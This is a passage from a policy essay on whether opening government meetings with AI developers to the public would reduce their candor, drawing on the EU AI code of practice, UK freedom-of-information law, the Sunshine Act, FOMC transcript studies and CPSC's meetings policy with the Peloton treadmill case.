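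### The drafting of the AI code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how much access a meeting list can miss. The code is a set of voluntary rules to help developers comply with the AI Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. The Commission received the final version in July 2025.

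Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl from April 2025, described separate workshops where model developers met the experts who chaired the working groups. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops. In their own sessions, they submitted questions in advance through an online platform, voted on which ones the AI Office should take, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups had one dedicated workshop, after the third draft. One participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

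The investigation drew on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. The third draft made that change. This fits the campaigners' view that developers had too much influence, but it doesn't show that the workshops were responsible, since the companies were also lobbying elsewhere.

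Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the invitation of developers to dedicated workshops as the code's "main addressees", according to the Commission's own page on the code. There is a reasonable case for giving developers a channel that others lacked, because developers have to carry out the rules and know which ones are technically workable.

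Complaints about the EU's AI code of practice continued through the release of its final version. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading US companies had obtained bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said of the final version that developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

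Bilateral meetings with the AI Office's managers should appear in the published lists. The workshops might not, because independent experts chaired them rather than Commission managers. The duty also doesn't cover the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, these consultants reviewed or summarized written comments. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups alleged the firms had conflicts of interest and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

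Outsiders can't tell whether the privacy of the workshops made developers more candid about risk. The campaigners' sources said that participants never received minutes, despite a commitment to share them. The confidential lobbying papers give little sign of greater candor, since they mostly repeated objections that Meta was already making in public.

### Brief minutes and withheld letters

The compulsory minutes have been much less detailed than the rule suggests. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade when EU transparency becomes theatre* (2025) describes an investigation by the news site Follow the Money into meetings with lobbyists, including Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The published minutes consisted of a mention of "current affairs" or a 25-word paragraph. Officials kept more detailed confidential minutes, which they released only on request and with heavy redactions. One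 person seeking fuller notes through the records-request website AsktheEU also called the published minutes "extremely brief".

Publication seems to have produced two sets of minutes for at least some meetings. This is bad for readers, but officials still have a usable account of what the company told them, and anyone who suspects an omission knows which meeting to ask about.

Requests for records can take a while. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho requested records of the code's drafting. His correspondence on AsktheEU shows that the Commission missed its extended deadline and then asked him to narrow the request to 15 documents. He learned that the Commission held five sets of workshop minutes, and it later sent him some documents.

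A reporter waited a year for letters that Meta, Google and Amazon had sent to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, according to The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026). A senior official refused to release them, saying this could "undermine their commercial interests", but the Commission gave way on appeal. Meta had complained about regulatory delays, Google had mentioned its investment in a Finnish data center, and Amazon had said it was "deeply committed to Europe". It is hard to see how releasing any of this could harm the companies commercially. The passages the newspaper described did not mention safety problems. An official's prediction of harm is not enough reason to withhold documents, and somebody outside the department needs to read them.

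### Requests to national governments

National governments were generally less open than the Commission. Vidal (2025), writing for The Good Lobby, reports that she and a colleague, Nasir Muftić, spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI. She lists the reasons six departments in five countries gave for withholding information.

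| Department | Response and ground |
|---|---|
| UK Department for Business and Trade | Released redacted records; cited personal data when it withheld officials' names, and also companies' commercial interests and expectations of confidentiality |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Refused because the work would exceed the legal cost limit |
| German Federal Chancellery | Cited extensive effort and potential fees |
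| Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment | Redacted records to protect companies' commercial interests and expectations of confidentiality |
| Spanish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | Refused to release minutes because it considered them internal notes |
| Danish Ministry of Digital Government and Gender Equality | Confirmed that meetings took place but said no one had taken minutes |

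According to Vidal, none of these departments argued that publication would make companies less honest about their models. The references to confidentiality come closest to that argument, since a company that expects confidentiality may say more. Cost and staff privacy are unrelated to candor. A routine contact log would avoid much of the cost, because officials would record each meeting as it happened instead of searching for records years later.

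The Danish answer raises the worry that officials avoid taking notes because someone may request them, but Vidal reports no reason for the missing minutes, and officials may not have thought the meetings worth recording. Minutes were also missing at the Commission before they became compulsory. EUobserver's *Missing* reported in 2019 that the Commission had no written record of what was said at several meetings between Commissioner Vera Jourova and technology companies. Jourova said that she didn't know why and that officials should have taken minutes. About six months earlier, a Commission spokeswoman had told EUobserver that she had no figures on how often commissioners kept minutes.

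A duty to take minutes addresses the missing record directly, though the Commission's experience suggests that officials may then publish very little of what they record. People are probably less tempted to write nothing after a meeting about AI testing than after a lobbying meeting, because an engineer who hears that a safeguard fails in one language needs the details to repeat the test. The notes most likely to go unwritten are those nobody needs for the next test, such as a developer's remark that its own staff disagreed about releasing the model.

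### British ministers' returns and AISI's agreements

British departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organizations, normally every quarter, so a meeting in early January may not appear until spring or later. The lists give the date, the organization and a few words on the purpose, but no minutes. Sessions between AISI's engineers and a developer don't appear, because no minister takes part.

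AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which refused Vidal's request on grounds of cost. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements because no British law requires developers to hand them over. The government has published its 2025 memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are broad statements of cooperation that have no legal force and do not set detailed terms for testing. AISI also publishes some of its findings. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint evaluations of one model from each company, and both companies later signed the memorandums. As in the American case, companies seem to tolerate a tester publishing its own results.

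### The exemption for "free and frank" advice

Anyone can request AISI's records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. A developer that wants to keep its documents private would probably look first to the exemptions for confidential information and commercial interests. Section 36 addresses candor directly, protecting information if disclosure would, or would be likely to, inhibit "free and frank" advice or exchanges of views. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains this exemption in *Section 36*.

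A department can use section 36 only if a separate exemption for policymaking doesn't apply. A "qualified person", who for a government department is a minister, must then give an opinion that disclosure would inhibit frankness. The opinion only has to be one a reasonable person could hold. The department must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

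Test results do not fit this exemption well. The ICO does not treat an exchange of data or purely factual information as advice or an exchange of views. A minister's opinion also does not help to exempt statistics. In a 2019 case about data from the prime minister's Facebook page, a tribunal held that the Cabinet Office had to show that disclosure was likely to do harm. An AISI engineer's doubts about a safeguard could be protected more easily than the test score that prompted them.

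Tribunals are generally skeptical of public bodies' claims that disclosure will have a chilling effect. In *Davies* (2019), the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings bind lower tribunals, said such claims should be treated "with some caution". The ICO says officials have known since 2005 that nobody can guarantee them confidentiality, and that civil servants have a duty to give robust advice anyway. It considers lobbyists even less likely to hold back, because they are trying to influence the public body. It gives little if any weight to the argument that disclosure leads officials to keep poorer records, since public bodies should keep adequate records regardless.

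These are good reasons to doubt that officials or lobbyists will fall silent, but they apply less well to a developer with bad news to report. Its engineers do not have a civil servant's duty to be frank with the government, and a company that voluntarily reports a defect is not pursuing its own agenda in the way a lobbyist is. The ICO's point about record-keeping also describes what officials should do, which may differ from what they do.

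The closest decided case is *Gary Murphy v Information Commissioner* (2021), which concerned the adjudicator who regulates the relationship between large pub companies and their tenants. Murphy asked for the adjudicator's communications with six pub companies about a 2017 advice note. The adjudicator's office argued that disclosure would make it harder to give advice and would make the companies less candid. The tribunal accepted this as a reasonable opinion and gave it weight. It then read the documents and concluded that the harm would be limited, because time had passed and the adjudicator had withdrawn the note. Only half the companies had objected to disclosure. The adjudicator had also consulted the companies but not their tenants, which strengthened the public's interest in seeing whether it had acted impartially. The tribunal decided in favor of disclosure, but added that records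 of future discussions would not necessarily be disclosed.

A private meeting between AISI and one developer is just as one-sided, and a tribunal might well reason the same way after the model's release. It could decide differently before release, because the ICO accepts that chilling-effect claims are strongest while an issue is live, and an unrepaired safeguard in an unreleased model is clearly a live issue.

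## Open meetings of American commissions and the Federal Reserve's transcripts

British tribunals mostly have to guess how people will behave if their words become public, but American records make it possible to come closer to measuring the effect. Since the late 1970s, the Sunshine Act has required dozens of federal commissions to meet in public. The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates has also published transcripts of its meetings, including some where members thought nobody outside would ever read what they said. In both cases publicity changed how officials talked to each other, but it is much less clear that it made their decisions worse.

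### When a conversation becomes a meeting

According to ACUS, the Sunshine Act requires a commission to announce any meeting of a quorum in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead. The rule applies wherever and however the quorum meets. *The Government in the Sunshine Act*, a 1977 note in the Duke Law Journal, says that a conference call can count as a meeting, but a chance encounter with a few passing remarks about work does not.

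How freely commissioners can talk in private therefore depends largely on the size of the quorum. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, any two commissioners can talk privately, so the chair can visit the other four in turn and learn how each plans to vote before the public meeting. On a three-member commission, any two members are a quorum, so they cannot discuss a case privately without first going through the Act's procedures.

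The Government in the Sunshine Act discourages members of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes over workplace safety citations, from discussing draft opinions with each other, according to a Cato Institute article by its former deputy general counsel. The commission routinely votes to close the meetings at which it decides cases. But if two commissioners later want to discuss the wording of the opinion, that conversation counts as another meeting, which they must announce and vote to close. Commissioners therefore stopped visiting or calling each other about drafts and sent staff lawyers instead. The former counsel objected that the President nominates commissioners for their own training and experience, yet the Act leaves them only a minor part in the discussion.

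In *FCC v. ITT World Communications*, the 1984 case on gatherings to receive information, ITT, an established carrier, sought to open private sessions that three members of the Federal Communications Commission had attended with European and Canadian officials to discuss overseas services. The three members made up the commission's telecommunications committee. The Supreme Court held that the Sunshine Act covers a subdivision of an agency only when it deliberates on matters within its formally delegated authority, and that these sessions fell outside the committee's authority. The Court also wanted to leave room for background discussions that clarify issues or expose differing views. The encyclopedia entry *Government in the Sunshine Act (1976)* describes such discussions as outside the Act. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on the ruling when it upheld the Nuclear Regulatory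 Commission's own definition of a meeting.

Congress left out agencies under a single head, such as the Commerce Department, partly on the grounds that one official makes the final decision, so there is no group deliberation to observe. The other reasons in the Duke note were practical. Supporters feared that a broader bill would fail, and some legislators wanted to try the idea on commissions first. Congress expected to cover single-headed agencies later, through separate legislation. The exemption for bodies like CAISI is therefore weak evidence that Congress thought their meetings needed privacy.

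### Fewer open debates

The Duke note predicted the two main ways around the Act: commissioners could talk in groups smaller than a quorum, or they could circulate memos and decide in writing. It also predicted that the need to debate controversial questions aloud would eventually limit the use of writing. Florida's attorney general had urged Congress to cover any conversation between two members, as his state's law did, and said the rule had caused no problems there.

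Agencies seem to have followed the formal rules fairly well. GAO's *Information Disclosure* (1988), a review by Congress's audit office, examined 47 meetings that selected agencies held in 1986 and found that 43 complied with the public notice requirement. But meeting notices don't show how much business commissioners conducted outside announced meetings.

ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) addressed that problem, following a study for ACUS by the political scientists David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas. It concluded that one of the law's clearest effects was to make decisions less collegial, meaning that commissioners less often tested their reasons on each other as equals before deciding. They had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in open meetings, and in some agencies they had switched to one-on-one conversations,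 messages carried by staff, and written votes. ACUS thought this weakened the commission as a group and strengthened its chair and staff. Congress had expected the inhibition to fade as commissioners adjusted to the law, but ACUS thought it had not.

People outside the agencies complained to ACUS that agencies closed meetings on technical legal grounds without a substantive reason. They also said they couldn't follow the open meetings because commissioners explained too little and the documents were hard to get.

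ACUS returned to the subject thirty years later. Its main research report was Bull (2014), *The Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century*. According to figures in that work from the law professor Bernard Bell, 14 of 32 agencies surveyed said they settled more than 75% of matters by written vote. Agencies varied widely in how much they used written votes.

That number may overstate how many agencies avoid debating in public. Agencies were already handling routine matters in writing before the Act, according to the Duke note, and the survey cannot separate those matters from debates that commissioners moved out of public view. An agency that votes in writing on 80 minor license renewals and debates 20 hard cases in public would be among the 14. Officials in the 2014 surveys repeated many of the old complaints, particularly that they could not brainstorm, but said they could generally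 do their work under the existing rules.

Most of the evidence on collegiality comes from officials describing their own experience. They have firsthand knowledge, but also an interest in working with fewer restrictions. Journalists have the opposite interest, yet the Cato article quotes ACUS's finding from the 1990s that representatives of press organizations accepted that commissioners were generally reluctant to have substantive discussions in public, and argued that the commissioners should change their behavior. The chilling effect on commissioners is therefore fairly well supported, but harm to their decisions is not. ACUS admitted in 1984 that nobody had devised an accepted way to measure whether the Act had made decisions better or worse.

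### The experiment Congress did not run

In 1995 a special committee of ACUS proposed a trial of five to seven years in which commissioners could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. The summary would give the date, time, participants and subjects, and describe the nature of the discussion. In return, commissioners would stop using written votes on important matters and hold regular public meetings where they could address what they had discussed in private. The press objected to the general idea of more private meetings, but the trial would have given the public a record of conversations that currently leave none.

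The proposal never reached a vote of the full ACUS membership. *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted* (Hernandez) reports that the work ended abruptly when ACUS lost its funding, and that the committee published its findings anyway so that its hearing and meetings would not be wasted. ACUS had reopened by 2014 and was still interested, suggesting that the trial run in several agencies because their dynamics differ so much. But it recommended only that agencies publish a short description of what they decide in closed meetings or by written vote, without attributing statements to anyone.

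### The transcripts that members didn't know about

The Federal Reserve accidentally ran a better experiment. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when full: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Only 12 vote at a time. The Sunshine Act doesn't bind the FOMC, which meets in private, but *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes the committee's practices as otherwise close to the Act's rules.

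Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed staff erased them afterward. Staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. Most members learned about the transcripts on a conference call on October 15, 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to become more open. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under further pressure, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally adopted the same policy for future meetings.

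Researchers can therefore compare what committee members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication. No comparable record exists of private debates before 1976 at agencies under the Sunshine Act, and none is public for meetings between AI developers and governments. The timing also helps the comparison, because the committee did not choose to open its records in response to a problem with its own discussions.

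Meade and Stasavage were the first to use the change this way, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They studied 1989 to 1997, a period with 72 meetings. In these meetings, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded in turn, and then the committee voted. The researchers used the transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with the proposal. Members did so less often after 1993, and the difference remained after controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

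They also checked whether members' votes changed. The Fed had published the votes both before and after 1993, so releasing the transcripts should not have affected them, and it didn't. But members less often argued against Greenspan's proposal and then voted for it. Before 1993 a member could object in the room and still appear united with the chairman in public, whereas afterward anyone could eventually read both the objection and the vote.

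### Shorter arguments and more numbers

Hansen and colleagues studied the same change but measured more than disagreement. They separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, from its discussion of policy, in which they have to react to the chairman. They used software that groups words into topics to estimate what each member talked about. Their main comparison covers the 19 members serving at the time of the change, over the four years before it and the four years after.

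After the change, members used about 30% more words in the policy discussion but made nearly 16% fewer separate statements, down from an average of 6.3 per member per meeting. Their speeches became longer and more scripted, with less back-and-forth.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The economy changed over those years, and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed some short interruptions. The researchers therefore also compared members with each other. Newcomers have the most to gain or lose from what outsiders think of their ability, so if concern about reputation caused the change, publicity should have affected them most. Anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as bad economic news, would not affect this comparison.

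| What changed after October 1993 | All members | Newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy discussion: statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Policy discussion: questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Policy discussion: numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |
| Policy discussion: estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |
| Economic discussion: numbers cited | +53.2% | +48.1% |
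| Economic discussion: share of time on data | No clear change | +24.3% |

The percentages are relative to the average before the change. The last column is the change for newcomers minus the change for veterans, so the −52.1% does not mean that newcomers' own questions fell by half.

Hansen and colleagues see two effects in these results, which they call discipline and conformity. Newcomers showed discipline by bringing more data to the economic discussion and raising a wider range of topics, which suggests that they prepared more. They showed conformity in the policy discussion, where they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the comparison using October 1990 as a false date for the change, they found almost no significant effects, so newcomers probably weren't already changing in these ways.

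The evidence that newcomers dissented less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues used the topics a member discussed to estimate dissent, with earlier hand-coded examples of disagreement as training data. When they used the hand-coded measure from Meade and Stasavage instead, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Comparing newcomers with veterans also would not show whether publication had made everyone equally cautious. The simple comparison could show this, but the editing and changes in the economy could distort its result. The total loss of frankness therefore remains uncertain even in the best measured case.

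### Whether the committee was better off

The two studies reach different overall judgments mostly because they measure different things. Meade and Stasavage measured disagreement and treated its decline as a loss, suggesting that it may have let Greenspan's views dominate policy, but they did not show that interest-rate decisions got worse. Hansen and colleagues also measured preparation and tried to determine which effect mattered more.

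Hansen and colleagues estimated each member's influence. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up topics the member had raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence rose relative to veterans'. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers conclude that newcomers' statements had become more informative overall, so discipline appeared to outweigh conformity.

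This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that influence is a sign of information. Greenspan might take up a newcomer's topic to dismiss it. A newcomer could also shape the next discussion with a well-prepared statement about employment data while keeping quiet about a more important doubt. The transcripts contain only what people said, so no measure based on them can directly count the doubts people didn't voice.

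In a more recent study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) try to measure the quality of members' advice. They used FOMC deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to model how members choose between recommending higher and lower rates. In the model, members have imperfect information about the economy, are biased toward one policy or the other, and want outsiders to think they are experts. They then estimated how often each member would have given the right recommendation if the committee had been either open or private for the entire period.

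They found that openness reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, although it hurt in booms and helped in recessions. In their model, recommendations improved mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their own policy leanings. This outweighed the distortions from conforming with colleagues or contradicting what the public expected. The conclusion assumes that mistakes in a boom and in a recession are equally bad, and depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates of which policy the economy needed.

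Both later studies favor openness, but they disagree about why it helps. Hansen and colleagues emphasize members' extra preparation. If that is right, publicity might improve any meeting where people could prepare better. Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that effort is the main issue, because governors and bank presidents already have large staffs and know that the decisions matter. In their account, the benefit depends on members having biases they would rather hide and gaining reputation from accurate advice.

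Officials may also have moved their disagreements into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The transcripts don't include those visits. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis after excluding all the governors except Greenspan. They kept the regional presidents, who were much less likely to have such conversations because they worked in other cities. The main results became stronger, so private conversations with governors probably don't explain them, although those conversations could still have replaced some of the argument in meetings.

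### An advisory commission that included AI executives

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was closer to the AI industry than the Fed and the regulatory commissions, which consist of officials. Congress created it in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission initially met in private.

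The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, sued to open the meetings and records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In December 2019 federal district judge Trevor McFadden in Washington ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020 and ruled that both laws applied. The commission then held its full meetings in public, online because of the pandemic, until it finished its final report in March 2021.

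The ruling shows that such a body can keep working after it is opened to the public. It gives little evidence about candor, because outsiders have no transcripts from before and after the change to compare. FACA's rules also generally allow subgroups to meet privately if they report to the full committee, so members could still settle difficult points before a public session. The executives were also there to recommend national policy, which they could do without mentioning faults in their own companies' models.

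### Applying the results to company meetings

When an FOMC member holds back a doubt, the committee loses one of 19 opinions, and colleagues with the same staff forecasts may raise the doubt anyway. A developer, by contrast, may be the only source of an unfavorable result about its model, and a company in a voluntary testing program can also decline to meet. These differences suggest that a chilling effect of the same size would do more damage in a meeting about an unreleased model than in an FOMC meeting.

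Concern for reputation may also affect developers differently from central bankers. A central banker who wants to look competent has to try to be right about the economy, since outsiders will eventually see how it turned out. A developer may be able to look responsible by leaving out a bad result, at least if officials are unlikely to find it. The improvement that Iaryczower and colleagues estimate for the Fed may therefore not appear when a company speaks about its own product. It would be more likely if government testers routinely checked what the company told them.

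The changes in conversation seem more likely to carry over. If CAISI announced that it would publish transcripts of its meetings with developers, a company would probably send people with prepared statements and carefully checked numbers. This would help if officials needed a reliable account of finished tests. But officials also learn by asking why a test failed or what else the staff noticed, and the number of questions fell sharply in the Fed's policy discussions. Junior engineers might become especially quiet, since they would be speaking in front of their managers as well as the government.

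Fed members became less likely to argue one way and vote another, partly because they objected less. Disclosure could also affect developers' meetings with officials in this way. A developer may tell officials privately that it is unsure about a safeguard while telling customers that the model is safe. A transcript would expose the contradiction, which might make the company's public statements more honest or might persuade it to stop mentioning its doubts to officials.

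Fed committee members changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. Delaying the publication of records from meetings with AI developers may therefore keep a safeguard's flaws from becoming public before they are fixed, but not reassure an employee who worries about looking foolish or disloyal later.

The level of detail probably matters more than the delay. According to Meade and Stasavage, the Fed had published a short account of each FOMC meeting since 1936, without attributing remarks to individuals. Members still had lively debates before 1993, while the Fed was publishing those accounts. In 1993, they began to expect that outsiders would read nearly every word they said, with their names attached. A contact log or a short summary is much closer to what the Fed published before then, so the Fed studies are poor evidence against either one.

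Leaving out speakers' names would protect a developer less than it protected FOMC members, because a meeting with one company has only one possible source. An agency could make the source harder to identify by publishing one summary of the problems several developers raised over a few months. Competitors might still guess which company raised which problem, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

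## Consumer product safety: staff meetings with manufacturers open to the public

The Sunshine Act opens meetings between an agency's commissioners to the public, but companies deal mostly with the agency's staff. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods such as toys and treadmills, also lets the public watch many staff meetings with manufacturers. Its policy is the closest existing model for opening government meetings with AI developers. But the agency discusses defects in a particular company's product in private, and a separate law restricts what it can publish about that company.

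### What the meetings policy requires

CPSC's *Meetings Policy* (1981) applies whenever even one employee meets face to face with an outside party, such as a manufacturer or consumer group, and discusses anything within the agency's jurisdiction. Commissioners can avoid the Sunshine Act by meeting a company one at a time or sending staff instead, but this policy still applies.

Most of the duties apply only to "substantial interest" matters, which are nontrivial issues likely to come up for a regulatory or policy decision. Developing a mandatory safety standard always counts. Questions about the progress of a petition and general discussions of how to interpret an existing rule don't.

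Staff must report a meeting for the agency's calendar at least seven days ahead, giving the likely participants and their affiliations, the subject in as much detail as possible, and who asked for the meeting. Staff who want to give less notice generally need the general counsel's approval. Anyone may attend, though usually only to observe. Within 20 days, an employee who attended must file a summary of the substance of the discussion, any conclusions and the names of those present. European Commission managers publish nothing until after a meeting and leave out the names of a company's representatives.

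The public can't attend a phone call, so staff have to write a summary of any call about a substantial interest matter, also within 20 days. The policy encourages staff to end such a call and insist on a meeting with public notice. The 1981 text doesn't mention video calls.

The exceptions are broad:

| Type of meeting | Advance notice | Public attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Matters below the "substantial interest" threshold | No | If the person chairing agrees |
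| Routine surveillance, inspections and investigations | No | No |
| Negotiating an individual case, including a proposed remedy, or discussing a legal action that involves the outside party | No | No |
| Discussions that would expose proprietary data | Yes | Closed for that part if possible, otherwise entirely; the general counsel decides |
| "Extraordinary circumstances" | Yes, with the reason | No; the general counsel decides for staff, and commissioners decide for themselves |
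| Meetings that outsiders host in a small room | Yes | The host may limit it, but must admit reporters |
| Meetings with other federal officials that outsiders also attend | Only if a specific matter under discussion is pending at CPSC | Same condition |
| Cooperation with state, local or foreign governments | No | No |
| Talks with Congress or White House budget officials about legislation or funding | No | No |
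| Certain conferences before companies bid on confidential contracts | No | No |
| Routine speeches by staff | Encouraged | No special rule |

The policy also exempts briefings for reporters, unless a reporter tries to influence the agency on a substantial interest matter.

A closed meeting may still need a summary, because the policy requires one for "all" meetings with outside parties on substantial interest matters and makes no exception for closed ones. Other laws may prevent the agency from publishing the summary.

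If several treadmill makers meet CPSC engineers to discuss a mandatory standard for rear guards, the public can watch. If one of those companies later meets the agency about children injured by its own treadmill, the agency can treat the meeting as part of an investigation and hold it without notice or an audience. A similar policy for AI would open a meeting with developers about a mandatory test for dangerous capabilities. A meeting about one unreleased model's results would probably stay closed because the results are proprietary. The policy would therefore open few of the meetings where a developer might admit a fault.

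### Whether the agency still follows the policy

The policy still appeared in federal regulations in 2026, including the section on calls, CPSC's *Telephone conversations*. CPSC staff were also still publishing records of their meetings. Eight of the ten entries for May 12 to 18, 2026 on the document list of CPSC's *Office of the Secretary* were meeting logs. Most involved groups that write voluntary standards for products such as lighters, wall beds and shower chairs. The trade publication Product Safety Letter was still printing a regular chart of CPSC meetings that November. This is good evidence that staff follow the policy at least some of the time, but only an audit could show how many meetings they leave out.

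The CPSC kept publishing the logs even when it had only one commissioner. President Trump fired its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and from August it had a single member, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026). The commission regained a quorum on September 8, 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). A lone commissioner has no colleagues to deliberate with, so the Sunshine Act had little to apply to, but the staff policy worked as before. The Commerce Department, which also has a single head, could probably adopt a similar policy for CAISI without waiting for Congress to extend the Sunshine Act.

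### What section 6(b) restricts

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (1972) limits what the agency can publish about a company that readers could readily identify. The agency must ordinarily send the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days before publication and give it a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the company claims a document is inaccurate and the agency decides to publish it anyway, the agency must give at least five days' notice. During that time, the company can ask a federal court to block publication.

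The agency can shorten these periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The notice rules don't apply if the agency has sued over an imminent hazard or has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

The Act gives more protection to the reports that companies must file. Section 15(b) requires a company to tell the agency immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency generally can't publish the report unless it has issued a complaint about the product, accepted a written settlement addressing the hazard, obtained the company's consent, or made a public health and safety finding. Congressional committees can still obtain the information.

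This confidentiality gives limited protection against lawsuits. Section 6(b) does not make the hazard reports immune from subpoenas or from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Congress did add that immunity for certain reports under section 37, a different part of the Act.

Congress also gave the public a searchable database, run by the agency, of injury reports from consumers, doctors, public agencies and others. It identifies the product and its manufacturer. People can learn about an injury this way even while the company's own report on the same product remains confidential.

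### The Peloton treadmill

Starting in December 2018, Peloton received reports, some describing injuries, that the rear of its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023), the agency alleged that Peloton moved a warning label to the rear of the machine and considered a design change years before it notified officials. Customers had no official warning during this time.

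On March 3, 2021, a six-year-old child died after being pulled under a Peloton Tread+ treadmill. Peloton (2021) said that it notified the agency within a day of learning of the death. While preparing its report, it learned from a doctor's entry in the agency's public database that another child had suffered a brain injury. It wrote to customers on March 18, and the agency announced an investigation. The public now knew about the death, but Peloton's report to the agency was confidential. By the time it reported, Peloton had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including the death and 13 injuries.

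The agency and Peloton then disagreed in private over a public warning. Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) reports that the Washington Post, citing an unnamed official, revealed the dispute hours before the agency released the warning. On April 17, CPSC (2021) urged consumers to stop using the treadmill and made the health and safety finding that allows shorter notice. To comply with section 6(b), it included Peloton's rebuttal in the warning.

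Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said people could keep using the treadmill if they followed the instructions. Its spokesperson told Good Morning America that 23 of the 39 incidents reported to the agency involved children. The company denied trying to delay the announcement and said it had been correcting errors.

On May 5, Peloton and the agency jointly announced a recall. By then the public count had reached 72 incidents, according to Consumer Reports' *Peloton Recall*. In January 2023, Peloton agreed to pay a $19,065,000 penalty to settle charges that it had failed to report immediately and had distributed 38 treadmills after the recall.

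The alleged delay in reporting was much longer than the delay in publishing. Peloton had been receiving reports for more than two years when the child died, and a CPSC commissioner said the child might have lived if the company had reported on time. Section 6(b) could not have contributed to this death, because Peloton had not yet reported to the agency.

The 45 days between the death and the warning and the 18 days between the warning and the recall may also have led to injuries, but the public figures can't show how many. The public count rose from 39 incidents to 72 between the warning and the recall, but many of the added incidents were probably old, because Peloton already knew of more than 150 by the time it reported in March.

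Section 6(b) probably explains only part of the 45 days. In a statement that CPSC published with the recall, acting chairman Robert Adler called the section a "gag order" that forces the agency to negotiate with companies, often for weeks, before any safety warning. But the agency also had to investigate, and its engineers were still testing the treadmills when he made the statement. The agency could have made its health and safety finding sooner if it had the evidence.

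Peloton allegedly delayed reporting even though the law required a report and generally kept such reports confidential. Confidentiality couldn't protect Peloton from the likely cost of a recall, just as it couldn't have protected Anthropic from the export controls. But Peloton may not be typical, because outsiders may never hear about cases in which a company reports promptly and the agency decides that no action is necessary.

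### The dispute over safety warnings

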